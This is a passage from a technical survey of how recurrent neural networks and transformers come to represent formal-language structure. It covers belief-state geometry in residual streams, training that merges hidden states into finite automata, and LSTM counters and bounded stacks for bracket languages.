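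In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this fractal in a transformer trained on next-symbol prediction. They recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer at each position and fitted a linear regression from them to the correct belief state. The fractal appeared in the regression's output. It became clearer during training, and it remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so it was not just a result of fitting a regression to so many numbers.

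In Mess3, distances between beliefs correspond closely to distances between next-symbol predictions, so the result might show only that the network represents its own predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore also tested the source with two random bits and a third that depends on them. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had kept information useful only for predicting later symbols, as the argument implies. However, the probe found this structure only when it read all the layers together.

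Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) provide the main evidence for recurrent networks in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers on Mess3 and on two sources that no probabilistic automaton with finitely many states can generate. For these two sources, a short list of numbers is still enough to summarise any prefix. The title refers to the mathematics of these summaries, which for one source is that of a single quantum bit, although the networks ran on ordinary computers.

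A linear probe recovered the correct summaries from all four kinds of network. In the LSTMs and transformers, the angles between summaries matched the theory with an R² of 0.99 or more. For the two stranger sources, the networks matched the summaries of a model that uses only the last three symbols much less closely, with an R² between 0.36 and 0.56. Networks with random weights gave poor fits. During training on the quantum source, the probe's error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 passes and kept falling as the networks' predictions improved.

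Four different architectures produced nearly the same geometry, so the source and the prediction task seem to explain it better than any one design does. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. The transformer's attention mechanism combines information from earlier positions in parallel, so it cannot update a belief one symbol at a time. Instead, it adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, which produces a different fractal. The layer after attention then turns that fractal into approximately the correct one.

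The prediction task does not determine every detail of the representation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer trained on five independent processes whose outputs combine into a single symbol. A full joint belief state would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about the five processes need only 10. The trained transformer used about 10. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost information, the network still learned separate beliefs first, although this made its predictions worse, and added the missing dimensions only gradually.

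*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) studies recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions rather than predict symbols. During training, their hidden states came to carry more information about the parts of the belief state that mattered for choosing well, and less about the other parts. A network trained to predict text can discard much less information, because almost anything that affects later text is relevant to its loss.

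### Belief states formed from a prompt

The researchers tested all of these networks on the same source they were trained on. Large language models can also adapt to a new pattern within a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) uses the theory of belief states to make quantitative predictions about this ability.

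In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on six openly available transformer models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, linear probes recovered the correct belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source.

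The researchers also tested whether the models used this information by overwriting the part of the activity that the probe had identified. The predictions remained about as accurate as the unaltered model's under two kinds of targeted change, but became much worse when the researchers substituted an unrelated belief state. The quotation and line-length cells in Karpathy's LSTMs had not been given this kind of causal test.

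The models' predictions were less impressive than the probe results. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor given only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that the inner layers usually contained better predictions than the final output, so the models did not fully use what they represented. The researchers had also picked sources that the models predicted well. Recent symbols often nearly determine the belief, so a high R² is compatible with a fairly short memory.

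### How much the argument establishes

The separation argument shows that a perfect predictor cannot merge prefixes that are not equivalent, but equivalent prefixes can still have different hidden states. Shalizi and colleagues prove that any set of states that predicts perfectly must either match the classes of equivalent prefixes or divide them more finely. A network that stored every prefix in full would meet this condition, and the 15-unit network on the Reber grammar does too. Accurate prediction can therefore explain why a network has the information an automaton would have, but not why its hidden states should collapse into the automaton's few states.

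The argument also doesn't establish what form the information takes. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The evidence that trained networks do represent belief states linearly comes from experiments. Shai and colleagues also note that a probe can detect a belief state but doesn't show how the network computes it.

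Exact separation is a weak condition, because even an untrained network usually gives two different prefixes slightly different hidden states. The difference helps prediction only if it is large enough, and lasts long enough, for the output layer to use it. The poor fits for networks with random weights show that training made existing differences usable.

The assumption of near-perfect prediction is a more serious weakness for real text. Suppose a network treats two equally common situations as the same but otherwise predicts as well as possible. This adds at most one bit, on average, to its total loss over all the text that follows, because one bit would be enough to identify the situation. If the distinction arises once in 10,000 characters, ignoring it adds at most 0.0001 bits per character to the loss. Networks trained on real text have losses of around a bit per character or more, so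 we can't infer from a good average loss that they track rare or distant dependencies. The argument is strongest for structure that is frequent and strongly affects what comes next, such as an open quotation or a nearby bracket.

The view also depends on the recurrent bottleneck, which forces everything the network knows about the past through one hidden state. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that without this bottleneck, a perfect next-symbol predictor need not form a belief state in the vector that feeds its output layer. The paper's example is a source that produces ACA or BCB with equal probability. The second letter is always C, so a transformer can use the same vector after A as after B. To predict the third letter, it can look back at the first and use different vectors for AC and BC. It achieves the lowest possible loss even though its vector after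 the first letter does not indicate how the string will end.

If A and B led a recurrent network to the same hidden state, AC and BC would as well, and the network would have to guess the last letter. The theorem is consistent with the results of Shai and colleagues, who found the belief states of one source only by reading all of a transformer's layers together. It applies to a single vector, and it describes what a perfect predictor could do, not what training usually produces.

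Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, restore the guarantee by adding a second training objective. Their transformer learns to predict the next symbol and to make its final vector at each step predictable from the previous vector and the new symbol. They prove that if both objectives are met perfectly, the vector must be a belief state. The second objective trains the transformer to update its vector in the way a recurrent network does by construction. So recurrent networks are under pressure to track structure both because the text makes that information useful for prediction and because the architecture can keep it only in the hidden state.

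## The view that training merges states into a finite machine

A network can predict well without merging equivalent prefixes, as long as it separates those that are not equivalent. According to the second explanation, gradient descent on a recurrent network still tends to give equivalent prefixes the same hidden state, even though no term in the loss rewards this. Once enough prefixes have merged, every symbol leads from one existing state to another, and the network is a finite automaton that can run on strings of any length.

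### From a tree to an automaton

The most direct evidence comes from van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment. They trained a simple recurrent network with 100 ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. The training set contained every string of 0s and 1s up to length 10, about 2,000 in all. Each string was labeled with its parity, and the network was trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the label, not to predict the next symbol.

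After each pass through the data, the researchers extracted an automaton from the network. They ran the network on every training string, recorded the hidden states, and noted which state each symbol led to. They counted two hidden states as one if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of all the hidden states.

The initial weights were small, so at first many strings had almost the same hidden state, and the automaton had only a few states with random outputs. As the network fitted the training data, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string. Such a tree is a lookup table that contains the right answer for each training string but no information about longer ones. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until no transition led to a new state.

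The error on longer strings barely changed while the tree was growing, then dropped suddenly and at the same time for every length the researchers tracked. The trained network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in training.

For parity, closing the automaton is enough to make the network correct on longer strings. Strings that share a state get the same output, and the network is right on all the training strings, so each state corresponds to a single parity. Once every string of length 10 shares a state with some shorter string, the training data include every transition out of every state, and each transition leads to a state with the correct parity. A longer string only repeats these transitions, so it also ends in a state with the correct parity.

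The final automaton still had far more states than the two that parity requires. Van Rossem and Saxe applied a standard algorithm that combines redundant states, and it returned exactly the two-state machine, which shows that the larger automaton recognized the right language.

### Why nearby hidden states merge

Two hidden states are unlikely to meet by chance in a space of 100 dimensions. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. Suppose the strings 111 and 1011 have nearby hidden states, and the output is correct for 111 but not for 1011. Both strings contain an odd number of 1s and so have the same correct label, which means that moving the hidden state of 1011 towards that of 111 also moves its output towards the correct label. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and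 for nearby states with the same targets, that direction sometimes brings them together.

The researchers turned this idea into a mathematical model of two hidden states. The model leaves out the details of the architecture. It assumes that gradient descent can freely move both states and freely adjust the map from states to outputs, which it treats as linear in the neighbourhood of the pair. If the two prefixes have different targets after any shared continuation, the distance between their states ends above zero. If all the targets agree, the squared distance ends at zero or at the following quantity, whichever is larger:

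A = d² − N k s

Here d² is the initial squared distance between the two states, and N is the number of continuations that follow both prefixes in the training data. The speed at which the hidden states learn, relative to the output map, is k, and s measures how strongly the outputs initially respond to the difference between the states. Gradient descent can remove an unwanted difference in output either by moving the states together or by making the output map less sensitive to the gap. The states merge completely when A is negative, which happens if they start close together, share many continuations and strongly affect the output.

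Van Rossem and Saxe then estimate d² and s from the lengths of the strings. This gives a merger condition with two parts. All future targets must agree, and

C < N G^(n−m)

C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between two hidden states. It is below 1, and smaller initial weights make it smaller. The shorter prefix has length m, and the shortest continuation has length n. In the parity data, n is 0 because each prefix is also a training string with its own label.

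Suppose G is 0.1. Two prefixes of length 5 share 63 continuations that stay within the limit of 10 symbols, counting the empty one, so the right-hand side is 63 × 10^5, or 6.3 million. Two prefixes of length 8 share only 7, but the right-hand side is 7 × 10^8, or 700 million. Longer prefixes merge more easily because the untrained network has already brought their hidden states closer together.

The trained network followed this pattern. Pairs merged only when the shorter prefix was above a certain length. Even above that length, some equivalent pairs stayed separate, possibly because they never came near each other during training. Both effects leave redundant states.

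All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a network that fits its training data perfectly almost has to produce this result. If it merged an odd string with an even one, it would mislabel one of them.

The predictions about weights and data are a better test, since perfect training accuracy doesn't guarantee them. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the scale of the initial weights and the size of the training set, and every network learned its training set. With large initial weights or too little data, the networks kept a tree of separate states and performed at chance on strings of length 100. With small initial weights and enough data, they got all of these strings right, and the boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. The same architecture trained on the same task can therefore become either a lookup table or a finite automaton.

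The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers were also not a side effect of all the states shrinking towards one point. Similar behaviour appeared with tanh units and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. Adding a sudden jump to the output map, which breaks the assumption of continuity, made the merging noisier but did not prevent it.

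In the simplest version of the model, the distance between equivalent states only shrinks, which doesn't explain why a tree forms first. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore built a version in which the two states can move at different speeds during training. The network applies its recurrent weights once per symbol, so a change in those weights should move the hidden state of a long string more than that of a short one. The distance between the two states can then grow before they merge. In the experiment, pairs of strings with very different lengths were more likely to move apart before merging.

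### Noise and stable states

Counting two hidden states as equal when they are only close leaves a gap in the argument, because a tiny difference between them could grow over thousands of symbols until the outputs differ. A network that works as an automaton on long strings must keep such differences small, and an older line of theory starts from this requirement.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the smallest automaton for the task. According to the online textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a network that does this robustly has a separate region of hidden states for each state of the automaton, with some room around the points inside it. A region can include every hidden state from which the network would behave as the automaton does from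 the corresponding state, so one region can contain many hidden states. Casey's theorem therefore does not require hidden states to collapse onto a few points, and is compatible with the redundant states in the parity network.

Casey also argued that a network with noise in its hidden state can perform only finite-state computations. Suppose, for example, that noise can shift the hidden state by up to 0.1 in any direction at every step, and that the network must never make a mistake. After any prefix, the possible hidden states fill a small region. The regions of two inequivalent prefixes can't overlap, because a shared hidden state would lead to an error on some continuation. A single unit with outputs between −1 and 1 has room for only about ten such regions. There are therefore finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, so the language is regular by the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

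Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, extended the result to networks that sometimes make mistakes. Under mild conditions on the noise, even an arbitrarily small amount limits a network to regular languages, as long as its answers are correct with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. They also found an error in Casey's proof, which assumed that a bounded space can hold only finitely many separate regions. But infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, for example those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. In the simple case above, the fixed size of the noise rules out such ever-smaller regions. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof*, supplied a valid proof.

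These theorems limit what a noisy network can do on strings of unlimited length, but they do not make its automaton small. If each unit has room for ten regions, 100 units have room for 10^100 regions, so a network that satisfies the theorems could still use a huge number of states. The noise argument alone therefore doesn't explain why a trained network should resemble the two-state parity machine.

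The kind of noise also matters. Maass and Orponen prove that a recurrent network can recognise any regular language without error if the noise has a small enough maximum size. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so every step carries some chance of a jump to a distant hidden state. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, show that information about early symbols then decays by at least a fixed fraction per step. For long strings, the network is therefore limited to a window of recent symbols, much like an n-gram model, and can reliably recognise only languages in which a fixed number of final symbols determine whether a string belongs. It can't recognise parity, or even the set of strings that begin with 0.

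That window can still be longer than any practical string. A unit that loses its value only when the noise exceeds eight standard deviations in one direction does so about once in 10^15 steps.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, tested the effect of noise on simple recurrent networks with 20 tanh units, trained on nine regular languages and on digit-by-digit addition. During training, they added random noise to each unit's input, in proportion to the unit's previous output. The tanh curve is steep around zero and almost flat at its extremes, so noise changes a unit's output less when that output is near 1 or −1. Training with noise pushed the active units to these extremes, whereas a typical unit in a network trained without noise used the whole range between −1 and 1.

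One of the languages forbids an odd-length run of b's after an odd-length run of a's. The network trained on it used only 4 of its 20 units, and its hidden states formed eight tight clusters. Each symbol sent all the points in a cluster to the same next cluster, as in a finite automaton. Combining the redundant clusters gave the smallest automaton for the task, with five states.

The researchers then pushed the hidden state out of its cluster at random and let the network continue reading. Within a few symbols, the state returned to the clusters it would otherwise have visited. The training strings had at most 100 symbols, but the networks made no errors on test strings of a million. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000. The LSTM failed much earlier on the language of strings that start with b and end with a, which requires remembering the first symbol throughout, while the networks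 trained with noise did not fail.

The recovery test is good evidence that these clusters work as stable states. However, Oliva and Lago-Fernández deliberately added the noise, along with a penalty that pushed unused weights toward zero. Their result shows that noise can produce a finite machine, but not that ordinary training does. Noise isn't necessary, since van Rossem and Saxe added none to their parity network.

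### Large weights and saturation

Large weights can have a similar effect without noise. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) analyses networks whose weights are all multiplied by the same number, as that number grows without limit. The output of each tanh unit approaches 1 or −1, which is called saturation, so in the limit a simple recurrent network has only finitely many hidden states. Merrill proves that saturated simple networks and GRUs recognise exactly the regular languages. This bound doesn't apply to LSTMs, because the values in their memory cells can keep growing.

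*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes saturation as a simplifying assumption, intended to exclude solutions that are impractical or impossible to learn. Whether training approaches saturation depends on the task. When the next symbol is certain, the softmax can never give it a probability of exactly 1, so increasing the weights can always lower the cross-entropy loss further. In ordinary text the next symbol is usually uncertain, and overconfident predictions raise the loss. Some units may still saturate, and several forget gates in Karpathy's LSTMs came close, but minimizing the loss does not require it. Saturation also cannot explain the main parity result, because ReLU units have no upper limit.

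Merrill's experiments include an exception to the saturated picture. He trained networks with two hidden units to predict strings made of a run of a's, an equally long run of b's and a final c. The runs had between 5 and 1,000 symbols in training and between 2,000 and 2,200 in testing. A saturated simple network with two units would have at most four hidden states, too few to keep count. The trained one reached 100% accuracy, so it must have stored the count in finer differences between hidden states. When Merrill added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the hidden state, its accuracy fell to 49.9%. The saturated description fitted the simple network only after noise had destroyed this way of counting.

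### From labelled strings to text

The parity experiment was well suited to merging because the language has a two-state automaton, the training set contained every short string, and each string had a correct label. A language model, in contrast, learns only from the symbol that came next. Different symbols may follow two equivalent prefixes by chance, and in the model of van Rossem and Saxe, different targets prevent a complete merger. With enough repetitions these differences should average out, which could still bring the hidden states close together. But long prefixes seldom repeat in real text, so N, the number of observed continuations that a pair shares, is small for most pairs, which makes the merger condition harder to meet.

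This view is also harder to apply to some probabilistic sources, such as Mess3, because they have infinitely many belief states. Merging states could reduce a network trained on such a source to a finite automaton only by making the network less accurate.

Recurrent networks also keep more distinctions than necessary on these sources. On the source made of five independent processes, Shai and colleagues found that about 95% of the variation in a simple recurrent network's 32-dimensional hidden state lay within 10 dimensions, the number needed to represent separate beliefs about the five processes. With a 64-dimensional hidden state, the variation spread over about 16 dimensions. In LSTMs, it spread beyond 10 even at the smaller size. Training still compressed the information a great deal, since both kinds of network remained far below the 136 dimensions that a joint belief would need for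 the same share of the variation. But a larger network kept more of the information it could have discarded, as the 15-unit network did on the Reber grammar.

No small automaton describes natural text or code exactly either. Remembering one variable name of eight lower-case letters takes 26^8 states, or about 209 billion. For text, it is easier to defend a weaker version of the merging view, in which part of the network acts as a small automaton while the rest of its hidden state varies freely. The quotation cells in Karpathy's LSTMs fit this description, although nobody disturbed one to see whether it would recover as the noise argument requires.

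*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) applies the idea to tasks that turn one string into another. It trains recurrent networks, clusters their hidden states and builds finite-state transducers, which are automata that write symbols as they read. The paper cites their strong performance as support for the claim that recurrent networks organise their hidden states much as finite automata do. The evidence is indirect, because the clustering itself imposes a finite set of states.

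Van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge that their theory of training is incomplete. It considers two states at a time and leaves out interactions among many states, the biases of particular architectures, regularisation and noise. They also caution that an automaton may not fully describe a network trained on more complex or continuous data.

Their comparison with a transformer suggests that recurrence matters. They trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Its hidden states showed no clear pattern of merging, but its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, first became more distinct and then merged. The attention result is fragile, because a noticeably higher or lower threshold for counting two patterns as the same would have given either a single state or the maximum number throughout training.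 Even if a transformer's hidden states merged, they would not form an automaton in the same way, because a transformer has no recurrent update to carry a merged state back to an earlier one.

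## The view that recurrent units act as counters and small stacks

The third explanation starts from the design of the units, which matters little in the merging view, where training produces the finite machine. An LSTM's memory cell can add and subtract, and a hidden state can store a short list of open brackets. A recurrent network can therefore provide the memory that bracketed text requires with one cell for a count or a few dozen units for a shallow stack. If gradient descent finds solutions that need few units more easily than those that need many, networks trained on markup and code should tend to acquire counters and small stacks, and their output should nest properly.

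Researchers have worked out the costs in detail. Whether low cost actually steers training is much less certain.

### Turing-completeness and its assumptions

In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, and that a single network of about 1,000 units can run any program. If recurrent networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, the computational resources a language requires seem irrelevant, and the networks' limits can't explain why their output resembles one class of languages more than another.

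The proof makes two assumptions that language models don't meet. The first is that the network can read the whole input and then keep running for as long as the computation takes, whereas a language model has to make a prediction after every symbol. The second is that the numbers in the hidden state have unlimited precision, which the construction requires because it stores an entire stack in the digits of one number.

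In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) calculate how soon this scheme fails on real hardware. To push a 0 onto the stack, the network replaces the stored number g with g/4 + 1/4. If the empty stack is stored as 0, repeated pushes give 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on, approaching 1/3 with each step a quarter the size of the last. A 32-bit number runs out of precision after roughly 15 zeros. The researchers add that training is unlikely to find such carefully balanced weights.

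### Counting at finite precision

Weiss and colleagues asked instead what a network can do when it takes one step per symbol and its numbers have limited precision. An LSTM's memory cell can count while its forget and input gates both stay at 1. It holds the count when only the input gate is at 0, and resets when both gates are at 0. Training can reach and maintain these settings fairly easily because large weights push a gate close to 0 or 1, where small changes in its input hardly affect it.

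A GRU has no separate memory cell. Its update is

h_t = z_t h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) u_t

where the gate z_t lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate u_t between −1 and 1. The new value always falls between the old value and the candidate, so it can never leave the range from −1 to 1. A GRU can count in small steps up to some limit, but only if it holds its gates at precise intermediate values, and the count goes wrong soon after it passes the range covered in training. The tanh in a simple recurrent network causes the same problem.

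An LSTM can count because it can keep all of a cell's old value and still add to it. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM variant whose input gate is always 1 minus its forget gate can't count without limit in a single cell. A simple network with ReLU units can count, using one unit for increments and another for decrements, but such networks are notoriously hard to train.

To test the theory, the researchers trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept strings of the form a^n b^n (n a's followed by n b's) and reject strings with unequal runs. In training, n went up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256, after which it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one extra b. The GRU made mistakes within the training range, accepting strings with one extra b once n exceeded 38 and with two extra once n exceeded 97. It stopped accepting correct strings above n = 198.

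In a second task, correct strings had n a's, then n b's, then n c's, with n up to 50 in training. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 100. The GRU wrongly accepted a string of 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, and rejected correct strings above n = 63. Plots of the LSTMs' memory cells showed one cell rising and falling with the count on the first task and two cells tracking the counts on the second, as in a machine with two counters. The GRUs had no units that clearly counted.

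### A worked counter

Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's eventual failure to gates that come close to their extreme values without reaching them. Suppose a cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. With a forget gate of exactly 1, it returns to zero after a^n b^n. If the gate is 0.99 instead, the cell loses 1% of its value at every step and ends below zero, by an amount that is easy to miss when n is small but grows with n.

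| Symbol read | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell, forget gate 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell, forget gate 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.97 | 1.94 | 0.92 | −0.09 |

For a constant forget gate f below 1, the cell holds 1 + f + … + f^(n−1), or (1 − f^n)/(1 − f), after n a's. The b's shrink this amount by a factor of f^n and subtract the same sum again, so the final value is

c = −(1 − f^n)² / (1 − f)

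At f = 0.99 this is −(1 − 0.99^n)² / 0.01, which is about −0.09 for n = 3, −0.9 for n = 10 and −40 for n = 100. If the output layer accepts any value within 0.5 of zero, the counter handles every correct string up to n = 7 and fails at n = 8. Training on strings of three or four a's would do little to move the gate closer to 1, because the errors at those lengths are small.

A smaller step for b can cancel the leak exactly for only one value of n, because the step would have to equal 0.99^n. The error at first grows roughly as n²(1 − f), so doubling the length quadruples it. To stay within 0.5 of zero up to n = 256, a constant forget gate must exceed 0.99999. Ordinary weights can achieve this, since a sigmoid gate (the usual kind in an LSTM) reaches this value with an input of about 12, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gate to exactly 1 once the input passes about 17.

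Unequal steps produce a different error. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 100 a's and 100 b's its value is 1, so one more b brings it almost to zero. Their LSTM made the same kind of mistake, accepting strings with one b too many.

### How memory grows with length

In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) extended the contrast between LSTMs and GRUs into a general ranking of architectures. For each architecture, they asked how many bits are needed to distinguish the hidden states a network can reach on strings of up to n symbols. They analysed saturated networks, as Merrill did in 2019.

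| Network | Bits of memory for n symbols | What it can store |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, GRU | Constant | The state of a finite automaton |
| LSTM | Proportional to log n | Counters |
| Network with an added stack | Proportional to n | Every open bracket, in order |

A counter that ranges from 0 to n has n + 1 possible values, so it needs about log₂ n bits. In this ranking, an LSTM can handle one kind of bracket at any depth but not two kinds, because no fixed number of counters can handle two.

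A network may be able to keep a count without being able to act on it. Merrill and colleagues compare the LSTM with the quasi-recurrent network, or QRNN, whose gates depend only on the last few symbols and not on the hidden state, a restriction found in many later linear recurrent networks. Both can count, but they differ in whether they can recognize strings that begin with a^n b^n, for any n above zero, and continue in any way. This task requires the network to detect when the count returns to zero and store that fact, because later symbols will change the count again. An LSTM can do this because its gates receive the previous hidden state. A saturated one-layer QRNN can't, whatever computation follows it. In the experiments as first published, LSTMs classified strings of 64 symbols from this task perfectly, while one-layer QRNNs did no better than always giving the more common answer.

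The ranking places the GRU below the LSTM, which fits less well with results on real text. Karpathy's best GRU predicted Linux kernel code slightly better than his best LSTM. Since a GRU can also count over a short range, unlimited counting may bring little advantage on code that rarely nests deeply, but it may matter more for text with many brackets. Weiss and colleagues observe that researchers who trained networks on sentence structures written as bracketed strings reported using LSTMs and not GRUs, and suggest this may not be a coincidence.

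### Shuffled and nested brackets

A counter for a^n b^n switches from counting up to counting down only once, whereas code opens and closes brackets repeatedly. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, tested recurrent networks on four languages with this repeated pattern. The first has one kind of bracket. The second and third shuffle two and six kinds, so each kind must balance but different kinds may cross, as in ([)]. These three languages need only one counter for each kind of bracket. The fourth has two kinds that must nest correctly, which requires a stack. After "([", the shuffled language allows either closing bracket, but the nested language allows only "]".

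The networks had three to eight units. At each step, they were trained to output the full set of symbols that could come next, which gave them more information than a language model gets. A string counted as correct only if the network got every set right. Training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the table gives the median accuracy over ten runs on strings of 52 to 100 symbols.

| Language | Simple network | GRU | LSTM |
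|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | 7.19% | 84.38% | 100% |
| Two kinds, shuffled | 2.75% | 93.12% | 99.35% |
| Six kinds, shuffled | 0.15% | 85.14% | 98.14% |
| Two kinds, nested | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

In an LSTM trained on six shuffled kinds of brackets, six of the eight memory cells each closely tracked the number of open brackets of one kind. An LSTM with one unit could learn one kind of bracket, and one with two units could learn two shuffled kinds. The networks failed on the nested language even when the strings were short. The median LSTM got only 36% of its training strings right, so greater length was not the main obstacle.

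Suzgun and colleagues also gave an LSTM a task that seems to require tracking nesting but can be solved by counting. They removed the last symbol from strings in the nested language and trained the network to supply it. An LSTM with four units soon did this perfectly. Only one bracket is open at that point, so counting each kind of bracket separately reveals which closing bracket is missing. The memory cells appeared to be counting in some complicated way. A network can therefore close a bracket correctly at the end of a long nested string without a stack.

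### The dependence on arithmetic

Theorists have described recurrent networks as Turing machines, counter machines and finite automata. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) trace such conflicting descriptions to different assumptions about arithmetic.

A recurrent network can be described by what each symbol does to its hidden state. Reading a symbol applies a function that maps each possible hidden state to a next state, and reading a string applies its symbols' functions in order. If the numbers in the network can take only finitely many values, strings produce only finitely many different functions. Together these functions form a monoid, a set of operations that includes doing nothing and in which applying any two in sequence gives an operation also in the set.

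Every language has its own smallest monoid. For parity, this monoid has two members, "do nothing" and "swap the two states", and swapping twice is the same as doing nothing. A network can recognise a language only if the language's monoid can be obtained by taking part of the network's monoid and treating some of that part's members as the same. This turns a question about weights and activation functions into one about finite algebra, and the test also works for networks with several layers.

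In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 2^24 rounds to 2^24, so an LSTM cell that counts up in steps of 1 gets stuck at 16,777,216. Rounding also means that addition is no longer associative, since (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 gives 0 but 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) gives 1. Proofs that rearrange sums may therefore fail on a real computer. According to Nowak and colleagues, Siegelmann and Sontag's construction can't even recognise all regular languages once floating-point rounding applies with a fixed order of operations.

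Discrete arithmetic can also expand what a network can compute. Nowak and colleagues show that one kind of linear recurrent network can't compute parity with non-negative floating-point multipliers but can with unsigned integers, which wrap around when they exceed their maximum value. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 128 to 0 twice gives 0 again, so a single number can switch between two states.

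*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) starts from the same limit. It treats every fixed-precision recurrent model as a finite-state controller and examines which external tools could make it more powerful. It finds a gap in expressive power between a tape-like tool and tools with finitely many states and a bounded interface.

For strings of practical length, an LSTM cell is still much better described as a counter than as an automaton with millions of states. But since every real network is technically a finite automaton, it is more useful to ask how many units a network needs for a given language.

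### A bounded stack in the hidden state

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, showed that RNNs can generate correctly nested brackets of k kinds up to a depth of m. They limited the depth because clauses in natural language rarely nest more than three deep. In their definition, a network generates a language if a single probability threshold separates legal from illegal next symbols after every legal prefix. They used a threshold because a softmax never gives any symbol a probability of exactly zero.

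With a fixed number of bits per unit, the network needs on the order of m log k units, while the best earlier construction needed on the order of k^(m/2). For k = 100 and m = 3, that is about 20 units (using base-2 logarithms) compared with about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The new construction uses exactly 3m⌈log k⌉ − m units for an LSTM and 6m⌈log k⌉ − 2m for a simple recurrent network, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With the same k and m, this gives 60 and 120 units.

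The earlier methods needed many hidden units because they treated the language as an arbitrary finite automaton, with no relation between one state and another. A stack has much more structure, so the network can reserve m groups of units, or slots, and store one open bracket in each.

The LSTM version works entirely through its gates. Slot 1 holds the bottom of the stack. When an opening bracket arrives, the candidate contains a copy of it for every slot, but the input gate writes it only to the first empty one, and the forget gate stays at 1 so that the other slots keep their contents. When a closing bracket arrives, the forget gate drops to 0 for the top slot and erases it. The output gate exposes only the top slot, which the output layer uses to determine which closing bracket is legal. After "([", slot 1 holds "(" and slot 2 holds "[". A "]" then clears slot 2, leaving "(" on top.

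A simple recurrent network has no gates, so its stack always keeps its top in slot 1 and shifts the rest. Adding a bracket moves the contents of every slot down one place, and removing a bracket moves them up. The same weight matrix applies at every step, so it can't make only the shift that the current symbol requires. Hewitt and colleagues therefore reserve space for two stacks. The matrix writes the result of adding a bracket in one and the result of removing a bracket in the other. The current symbol then sends a large negative input to the wrong stack, which sets it to zero. Sutskever's 2011 network, in which each character selected its own matrix, could in principle have managed with one stack.

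To save space, each slot stores its bracket as a binary code. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so it can confuse brackets that have simple codes. If two brackets have the codes 01 and 11, a detector for 01 responds equally to both. Appending the opposite of each digit turns the codes into 0110 and 1100. A detector for 0110 then finds two matching 1s in the first code and only one in the second, so a threshold can separate them.

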